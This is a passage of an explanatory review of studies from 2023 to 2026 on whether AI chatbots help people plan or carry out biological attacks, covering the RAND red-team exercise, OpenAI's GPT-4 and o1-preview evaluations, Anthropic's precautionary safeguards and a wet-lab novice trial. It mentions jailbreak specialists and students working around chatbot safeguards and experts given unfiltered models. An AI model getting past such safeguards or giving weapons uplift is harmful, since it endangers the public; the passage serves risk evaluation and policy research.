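| Teams | Viability | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility |
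|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.06 |
| Internet and chatbot A (4 teams) | 3.64 | 3.63 | 3.94 |
| Internet and chatbot B (4 teams) | 2.96 | 3.13 | 2.81 |
| All chatbot teams (8 teams) | 3.30 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

The chatbot teams scored 0.22 points lower on viability than the internet-only teams, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). None of the other differences was statistically significant either. The largest gain was in operational planning, where teams using chatbot A scored 0.88 points higher. In biology, the subject of most of the public concern, both sets of chatbot teams scored lower.

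Mouton and colleagues still found disturbing passages in the chat logs. They now called these "unfortunate outputs" and judged that they generally repeated what was already available online. The headline of RAND's newsletter had also changed, to *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Between October and January, the question had shifted from whether somebody could misuse AI to whether AI made a difference, which is what 1a3orn had wanted researchers to answer.

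### How much the RAND result shows

With four teams in one group and eight in the other, the study could detect only a large effect, which Mouton and colleagues put at about one point or more. The 12 scores they published imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the study cannot rule out that chatbots gave modest help. But a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average score only to 4.3, below the 7 needed for a plan to count as satisfactory.

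The report's conclusion is stronger than this. Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. But the internet-only teams also failed to produce a satisfactory plan, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the task, or the teams themselves, more than the chatbots. The researchers acknowledged both possibilities and added that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

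The chatbots' refusals also affected the outcome. Chatbot A declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. Chatbot B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team was pleased with chatbot B and said they had found the information they needed, but their plan scored 1.98, the lowest in the main experiment. This is a reason for caution about the hackathon, where all but one participant had reported that the altered model was much more helpful than the original.

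Three extra teams all had chatbots, and their scores depended heavily on who was in them. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so these scores cannot show whether AI helps people who know little biology. A team of specialists in getting past chatbots' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. The researchers attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature and found that skill in getting past safeguards had made no difference. Only four graders scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

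Walsh (2024) concluded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Walsh also objected that RAND had tested only planning but announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. RAND's report did not name the models, so other researchers could not check whether the result held for a different one.

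Before the results came out, 1a3orn had made the opposite criticism, that the design might give the chatbot teams an unfair advantage. RAND barred all teams from using printed books, but 1a3orn suspected that the chatbots had learned from textbooks. Such an advantage would have raised the chatbot teams' scores, so it cannot explain why they did no better. 1a3orn had also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15 million and that RAND's president sat on a trust that helps to govern Anthropic. RAND's null result is evidence against 1a3orn's suspicion that research with this funding would always find a danger.

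### After the internet-only group

An internet-only group soon became an expected part of studies that measure uplift. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, also from January 2024, had one, as did the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. By March, Walsh could review the RAND and OpenAI studies without having to argue for such a group, and concentrated on the number of participants, the choice of scenarios and the scoring. 1a3orn's essay helped to establish that a study without this comparison could not support a claim about uplift, and one of the authors it criticised agreed. The essay cannot have inspired RAND's design, which was already public when the essay appeared.

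In the MIT study, Gopal and colleagues compared a model without safeguards to one with them. In the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues compared models with safeguards to the internet, and said explicitly that they had not examined models without them. Neither study compared a model without safeguards to the internet, which is the comparison that matters most for a policy on releasing weights. OpenAI came closer by giving experts a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards and comparing them with experts who had only the internet, although GPT-4's weights were not public.

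None of these studies showed that missing information is what stops attackers. Mouton and colleagues noted that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in a terrorism database covering 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median of zero deaths. (That is about 0.02 percent; their report misprints it as 0.0001 percent.) Such attacks could be rare because they are very hard to carry out, or because terrorists lack interest in them.

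The finding also applied only to the models RAND had tested. Mouton said at the time, as DailyAI reported, that later models might close the knowledge gap that those of 2023 had not. In December 2025 RAND published a paper by two other authors who believed that newer models had increased the risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that safety assessments had relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that this could create a false sense of security.

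## Biological weapons: how two OpenAI findings were disputed in 2024

Critics of the two MIT studies said the studies made chatbots look more dangerous than the evidence allowed. In 2024 OpenAI published two findings about its own models that drew the opposite complaint. It reported in January that GPT-4 gave people at most slight help in finding the information needed for a biological attack, and in September that a newer model, o1-preview, did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat. The main critics were Gary Marcus, who objected to the statistics, and Luca Righetti, who objected to what OpenAI had inferred from its test scores, and neither argued from experience in a biology laboratory.

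### The GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people. Fifty were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in the subject. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also took part in RAND's study, wrote five tasks covering the stages of an attack from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

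A virologist from Gryphon scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the scores. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI warned that these gains might only reflect the length of chatbot answers. GPT-4 did not save time, make the tasks feel easier or lead to more original answers.

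OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that none of the differences was statistically significant. Bloomberg then reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

### Marcus and the correction for multiple comparisons

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University with a background in experimental psychology, had reviewed papers for scientific journals for more than thirty years. He is also a prominent critic of the AI industry. He accepted OpenAI's experimental design for the sake of argument but criticized the statistical analysis, particularly its use of the Bonferroni correction.

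Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would have less than a 5 percent probability of producing one at least as large. A single test therefore carries a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the risk grows with the number of tests. Fifty independent tests of a useless drug have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction prevents this increase by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests.

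OpenAI ran a separate test for every measure, task and group. It did not state how many tests it corrected for, but five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, which would lower the significance threshold from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. If it corrected for the accuracy tests separately, there would be 10 tests and the threshold would be 0.5 percent.

A hypothetical example shows how much this raises the bar. Suppose that scores on each task have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, of 2 points. With 25 people on each side, the gain on a single task would have to be at least this large to count as significant:

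| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Gain needed on one task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 0.5 percent | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 0.1 percent | 1.85 points |

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss a real effect. If GPT-4 truly raised scores on a task by 1 point, the study would have about a 54 percent chance of detecting the increase without the correction, and about an 8 percent chance with the correction for 50 tests.

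Marcus argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one looks interesting. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model made people more accurate, so he thought it should have combined the accuracy scores and run a single test.

If the researchers combine the scores, they need only one test, so the threshold stays at 5 percent. Luck also affects each person's average over five tasks less than it affects a score on one task. In the example, if someone's score on one task is only weakly related to their score on another (a correlation of 0.2), the standard deviation of the averages is 1.2 points instead of 2. The probability of an average gain of at least 0.88 points arising by chance would then be less than 1 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the same gain on a single task. The experts' gain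 would become statistically significant, but the students' gain of 0.25 points would still be well within the range of chance.

OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. It did not specify whether this applied to experts, students or both, but the size of the gains suggests that it meant the experts. In March Walsh reported the objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and wrote that the results would have been significant without the adjustment. This is slightly too broad, since the footnote covers only total accuracy.

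### Weaker parts of the objection

Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent like coin tosses, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few better researchers, they could have raised its results on every task.

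His most striking figure came from the formulation task, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He wrote that on one interpretation GPT-4 had made experts four times more likely to succeed. The numbers are too small to support this. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. Marcus had also picked this result out of ten, a practice the Bonferroni correction guards against.

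He complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, but an appendix in the current version of the paper names it. He was right that a null result from groups of 25 could not show that GPT-4 was harmless, and that a later model might do more.

### What the GPT-4 data support

The data support Marcus on the main statistical question. The version of GPT-4 given to experts probably helped them write somewhat more accurate answers. A single test of total accuracy suits the study's purpose better than 50 separate tests. Some doubt remains because nobody had committed to that test before seeing the results, and Marcus himself called for a larger study with one test registered in advance.

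OpenAI made a similar case against its own method. It wrote that standard statistical techniques aim to avoid false positives, but that a false negative could be far worse in a study meant to warn of danger. Although the results were not statistically significant, OpenAI also interpreted them as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. This view is sensible but hard to reconcile with the choice of such a strict correction.

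"Mild" fairly describes an average gain of less than one point out of ten, but "at most" is harder to defend because, in the hypothetical example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the experts' gain would run from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. OpenAI also acknowledged that no one knew how many points would make a practical difference.

The results for students are even less clear. For security reasons, OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards, so their smaller gain does not show that novices are harder to help. Marcus, however, took the results to mean that non-experts were less of a worry. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

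Walsh also criticized the scoring because participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. He further objected that OpenAI had measured access to information but described its finding as one about "biological threat creation". OpenAI itself had been surprised by how easily people found dangerous instructions with an ordinary search, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back.

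Walsh noted that independent funding would avoid the apparent conflict of interest in company studies, but would not by itself give outside researchers access to models without safeguards. OpenAI's experiment depended on such a model, so nobody else could have repeated it without the company's cooperation.

### The claim about o1-preview

The second dispute was about a safety rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical. In biology, Medium meant a model gave experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. High meant it could enable someone with only basic training, such as an introductory university course, to create one. OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated High until it had added enough safeguards to lower the risk.

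OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview Medium in the model's system card, a report on safety tests published with its release. It had rated GPT-4o Low a month earlier. OpenAI stated that o1-preview did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this required "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

Some other results in the card were less reassuring. Biologists with doctorates compared answers from a version of o1-preview without safeguards to some of the best answers experts had written using the internet. They preferred the model's answers for accuracy 72 percent of the time, and judged its procedures easier to carry out in a laboratory 74 percent of the time. The biologists were comparing written instructions, so the results did not show whether a novice could follow those instructions.

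OpenAI was developing a practical laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview without results from that test. It used three multiple-choice tests as an early indication of laboratory skills.

Righetti examined the three tests in November 2024. He worked for Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of them, but wrote in a personal capacity. He argued that a test could support OpenAI's claim only if it was clearly easier than helping a novice and o1-preview clearly failed it. He found that none of the three met both conditions.

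| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 73 to 75 percent (near-final versions), 81 percent (final) | About 79 percent, with internet access |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge test | 67 to 69 percent (near-final versions) | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 36 to 39 percent (near-final versions) | About 60 percent, with specialist software |

### The three tests

FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, created ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about flawed laboratory procedures. Righetti thought it was easier than real laboratory work, particularly because the questions are multiple-choice, so a clear failure would have been good evidence that the model could not help much. But o1-preview did not fail, and the final model scored 81 percent. FutureHouse had already published an expert score of about 79 percent, which OpenAI left out of its system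 card.

The test from Gryphon Scientific covers tacit knowledge. OpenAI published no sample questions and no expert score, and without an expert score nobody could tell whether 69 percent was poor or excellent. Multiple-choice tests often contain errors, and Righetti noted that only 43 percent of the virology questions in one popular benchmark were error-free. On a test with similar flaws, even a specialist might not score much above 69 percent. He also questioned OpenAI's claim that o1-preview had done "non-trivially" better than GPT-4o, because the difference was less than three percentage points.

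The questions in Cloning Scenarios are about the results of multi-step procedures for copying and joining pieces of DNA. This was the only test on which o1-preview clearly did worse than experts, scoring 39 percent when they scored about 60 percent. Guessing would score 20 percent. OpenAI used only 33 questions, so the model's score is imprecise, but the gap between it and the experts is probably real.

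Failing a test as hard as Cloning Scenarios does not show that the model would be useless to a novice with a simpler problem. FutureHouse designed the test to measure help with professional research, and its experts needed 10 to 60 minutes and specialist software for each question. The model had no such software and had to answer without breaking the problem into smaller parts with a user. However, Righetti also reported that when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models access to DNA software, it found "no clear effect" on their cloning scores.

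A model's score when tested alone may also be a poor guide to what a person can do with it. Righetti pieced together OpenAI's scattered results on an earlier set of written questions. Novices had apparently scored 20 to 30 percent with the internet alone and 50 to 70 percent with both the internet and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o alone later scored close to zero. He cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or how it marked them between the tests.

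Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. He did not claim that the model was dangerous. His was a fair reading of the three tests, though OpenAI's conclusion may still have been correct. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used stronger models, did not settle whether it was.

### Who counts as an expert

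In the discussion that followed, the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting in biology, raised a problem with expert scores themselves. Tests meant to measure similar abilities gave inconsistent results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 48 and 53 percent, but scored 7 and 17 percent on BioLP-bench.

Another participant asked whether this still mattered once the models were compared with people. Experts and o1-preview had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, so BioLP-bench might be harder. Its creator agreed that these particular results were consistent, but was unsure whether the two groups of experts were comparable. The BioLP-bench experts had been graduate students because of a lack of money, while FutureHouse had used scientists with doctorates.

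Righetti had cited BioLP-bench as further evidence that o1-preview was close to expert level, because the model scored 36 percent and the experts scored 38 percent. If more experienced scientists would have scored higher, the model was more than two percentage points behind expert level.

### New expert baselines

By January 2025 OpenAI had filled several of the gaps. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, it recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience to set a baseline for ProtocolQA. It also changed the questions from multiple choice to written answers, which made the test harder and more realistic. The median expert scored 42 percent, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54 percent. The new model, o3-mini, scored no more than 23 percent.

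The card also included expert scores for Gryphon's tacit-knowledge test. The experts' consensus answers scored 80 percent, while an expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four-fifths of the group, scored 63 percent. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview's September score of 67 to 69 percent was above that level, and Righetti was right to suspect that it might match the performance of most individual experts, though it was below the score for their consensus answers.

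OpenAI no longer listed Cloning Scenarios among its tests. It had added BioLP-bench, on which o3-mini matched the expert baseline, and a set of virology questions from SecureBio, on which every model shown beat the average human score. OpenAI still rated o3-mini Medium risk, but now wrote that models could not "yet" replace laboratory skills.

The changes closely match Righetti's criticisms. He had asked for expert scores and suggested that OpenAI try other troubleshooting tests, such as BioLP-bench. His critique may plausibly have influenced OpenAI, but the timing does not prove it. OpenAI said it made the new version of ProtocolQA to be harder and more realistic, and did not attribute it to a critic. It had used expert comparisons for its written questions before Righetti wrote, and may already have been planning to extend them. Recruiting and testing 19 scientists also takes time, so that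 work may have begun before his critique.

Righetti had also noted that most of the scores in the September card came from a near-final version of o1-preview. The problem recurred in December, when OpenAI released the full o1 model with a new card. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its risks, complained that many of the tests had used an earlier and weaker version. Mowshowitz is not a biologist, but the objection did not require expertise in biology. Low scores from a weaker model cannot establish that the released one is safe. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed that the company had run the safety evaluations on an earlier version, which was worse at following instructions.

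### The "High" designation

OpenAI's public position changed in February 2025. Its *Deep research System Card*, about a tool that searches the web and writes reports, kept the Medium rating but warned that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected them to cross the High threshold soon. In April it repeated the warning for its model o3, which it judged was still below the threshold.

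The expert baselines did not clearly support this warning. The deep research tool scored at most 28 percent on the written version of ProtocolQA, well below the median expert. One version of o3 with web access initially scored 43 percent, just above the median, but OpenAI later lowered the figure after doing more to exclude answers the model might have found online. But a model does not need to match a scientist with a doctorate to be useful to a beginner, and OpenAI had no comparable baseline for beginners.

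OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) stated that upcoming models would probably reach the High capability level. It said the company was investing in laboratory studies with novices but gave no results, so OpenAI's public evidence still lacked the most direct test of the September 2024 claim.

In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as High. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with this classification, and explained that this meant the model could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI itself claimed less, saying in the *ChatGPT agent* card that it had no "definitive evidence" of such an ability and had chosen the classification as a precaution. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold.

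The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. SecureBio, which tested it for OpenAI, found that it performed about as well as o3 on many tasks but better on those that required collecting and analysing several sources. It correctly answered four of ten difficult questions of this kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's errors could cause even semi-experienced people to lose months of work.

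The decision changed how OpenAI argued that its models were safe. As *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* explains, the company had previously argued that they lacked dangerous capabilities. It now relied on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people used it. Critics now needed to examine those safeguards, because a flaw in them mattered more than a disputed test score.

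The new approach resembles Righetti's argument. In 2024 he objected that OpenAI's tests could not rule out the High level, and in 2025 OpenAI applied High safeguards without proof that its model had reached that level. But OpenAI cited the gradual improvement of its models and the severity of the possible harm as its reasons. It had been predicting the change since February, and would probably have made it even if nobody had criticised the o1-preview card. The evidence that Righetti influenced OpenAI is therefore much weaker here than for the expert baselines. Marcus's critique is even harder to connect to the decision, which was based on newer models and different tests.

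Some specialists welcomed the precaution. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommended it as a model for other developers. In its *GPT-5* card, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its next major model, again without definitive evidence. It was still treating new releases as High in biology and chemistry in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

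## Biological weapons: exam scores against work at the laboratory bench

By early 2025 the best AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests of laboratory know-how. In May Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with little training to make biological weapons. Scholars of past weapons programmes objected that the written tests leave out the hardest parts of the work. In February 2026 researchers published the largest trial so far in a real laboratory, where novices with AI finished a demanding sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But nearly everyone failed, so the trial could not rule out that AI helps.

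### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its questions ask how to fix problems in virology experiments, and many include an image. According to Ho and Berg, the question writers chose problems that matter in practice, tried to avoid any with answers that could be found online, and often drew on tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg thought the test was more informative about real danger than the other two public tests that AI companies used most.

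Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. The best models scored about 45 percent, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the virologists.

Both scores look low partly because a question counts as correct only if the person or model picks out all the true statements in a list. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74 percent of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get the whole question right only 22 percent of the time. A model that was right about 85 percent of single statements would score 44 percent. On these assumptions, the model's score is twice the virologist's, but its lead on single statements is smaller, with an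 error rate of 15 percent against 26 percent.

The test conditions were also unlike those in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask somebody or run it again. The scores are good evidence that models contain a great deal of knowledge about why experiments fail, but weaker evidence of how much beginners would benefit.

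### Anthropic's precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had designed this level for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

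The company did not say that Opus 4 could do this. It called the decision precautionary and provisional, and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI gave much the same reason two months later when it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with Claude as well. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with the internet alone, well below the fivefold threshold that Ho and Berg found confusing. Trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants, so a few unusually good or bad plans could have changed the result substantially. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was not sure how uplift in such an exercise translates into the real world, and said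 it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge.

### The objection from the history of weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University and studies how states and terrorist groups have tried to make biological weapons, thinks that assessments like these focus on the wrong obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley trained in economics and defence policy rather than biology. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would remove the need for skill. Synthetic biology and gene editing prompted such warnings before AI did.

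The main historical example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until a team of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years of experiments, for a total of five years, and the result still differed from the original.

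A chatbot's instructions are also a protocol, so on this view they have the same limits. A novice cannot tell when they are wrong. Even correct instructions have to suit the local equipment, supplies and even water. Some knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when its members separate. The work also has several stages that need different skills, and a handling mistake between stages can ruin all the earlier work. All this is harder in secret programmes, because the measures that hide them also stop people from learning from one another. In a 2025 commentary for the University of Cambridge, Norwood similarly called the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

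Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would therefore focus policy on export controls and treaty inspections, which disrupt the supply of expertise and compatible equipment, and delay rules for AI until studies show what scientists can do with it. The Stepnogorsk case is strong evidence that written instructions were not enough for a factory making a military weapon, but it is less informative about a small group that would accept something much cruder. The factory's staff also had no tool that could answer questions at every step, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that answers in words would have been enough.

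Jia and colleagues, the SecureBio scientists with long laboratory experience, replied to this argument in October 2026. They think basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, while following a whole procedure or recognising a common failure takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and expert judgement takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that many people have them: US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter the iGEM competition in synthetic biology each year.

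Most of those students had teachers, so the figures don't show how a beginner would manage alone. Jia and colleagues themselves class the problem at Stepnogorsk, adapting a process to a new site, as one of the slow ones. The two sides disagree less about how long skills take to learn than about which skills an attacker would need. The second question is hard to settle in public because a convincing answer would describe the easiest route to a weapon.

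### Epoch AI's review

Ho and Berg had already considered this objection in June 2025, when they reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing. The others relied heavily on question-and-answer benchmarks, which made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had soon overtaken experts on most of the public benchmarks.

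A low score on such a test is reassuring, but Ho and Berg found a high score very hard to interpret. They could say little about most of the private tests because the companies had withheld so much information. None of the company tests they examined measured physical laboratory skill, and at best a few touched on how an attacker would get access to a laboratory. They concluded that the evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons was not strong.

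Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. The tests covered a decent part of the route to a weapon, and the models did well on them. Virologists describing the risks did not treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Several specialists commented on the review, including Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who had helped create the virology test that Ho and Berg rated most highly.

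Their position makes sense because a missing safeguard could do far more harm than an unnecessary one. But it would apply to almost any capable model, so a company that accepts it also needs to know what evidence would justify relaxing its safeguards. Ho and Berg thought physical experiments were probably necessary to answer the sceptics, and suggested running them regularly, perhaps every six months.

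### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind that summer for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, had argued in 2024 that OpenAI's tests could not support its claim about o1-preview. He had since moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the study. The first two each had a representative on the board that advised on the design and authorised publication. AI companies also helped with the design and operations. These organisations had an interest in the result, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them.

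The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots.

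Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Together, the five tasks simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

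| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3 percent | 68.8 percent |
| Cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5 percent | 79.7 percent |

AI seemed to help most with cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. The difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025). The second comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

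Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement and reach significance more easily than the usual two-sided tests. They did not correct for testing four tasks separately because, they argued, each task measured a distinct skill. OpenAI had applied a strict correction in its study of GPT-4, and Marcus had criticised it for that. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 1.25 percent, and neither cell-culture result would meet it. The benefit is plausible, but a second trial would have to confirm it.

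After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which can detect a pattern too weak to show up in any single task. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval), and about an 85 percent probability that AI helps at all.

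The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people took part in every task and anyone who failed at an early step also missed the later ones. But it does suggest that AI helped people get started.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suspect that people learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from a demonstration than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

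Some people in the AI group may have used the chatbots badly. Two-fifths of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment can help a model identify what has gone wrong. But people who used AI more, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed the results much, at least on that task.

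### Nine successes among 153 people

The main comparison depends on the nine people who finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished them, that group would have been ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

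In percentage points, the published counts imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The data rule out the much larger effect the researchers had planned the trial around, an increase from about 19 percent to 40 percent. Under the trial's conditions, the models of mid-2025 did not enable even a fifth of novices to complete the sequence.

How reassuring this is depends on how many people would try, because the trial cannot rule out a rise from 6 to 12 percent. Such a rise would matter little for one small group but a great deal across many attempts.

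Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, says the results suggest "a positive trend". That is fair for the intermediate steps and the pooled estimate, but not for the core sequence, where the AI group did slightly worse.

The trial's results surprised most of the specialists and forecasters whose predictions were examined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and several of them lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. In an essay for METR (2026) on the trial's practical lessons, Righetti valued the internet group's results in their own right, because specialists had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points, researchers will know that it is well above any gain consistent with the 2025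 data.

The internet group's results give each side of the argument about tacit knowledge some support. More than half of the group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or a chatbot, as Jia and colleagues would expect. But very few could put three tasks together, which is closer to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict.

The trial also left out much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers hardest. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not require participants to use the product of one task in the next. Even a large benefit from AI would therefore not have shown that an amateur could set up a laboratory and run a whole project. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants had at most 156 hours, about four full working weeks, and the rules barred them from studying the techniques at home.

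### Larger gains at the computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, reported a much more striking result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*: novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and people could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Four of the sets had scores from experts who had used the internet, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

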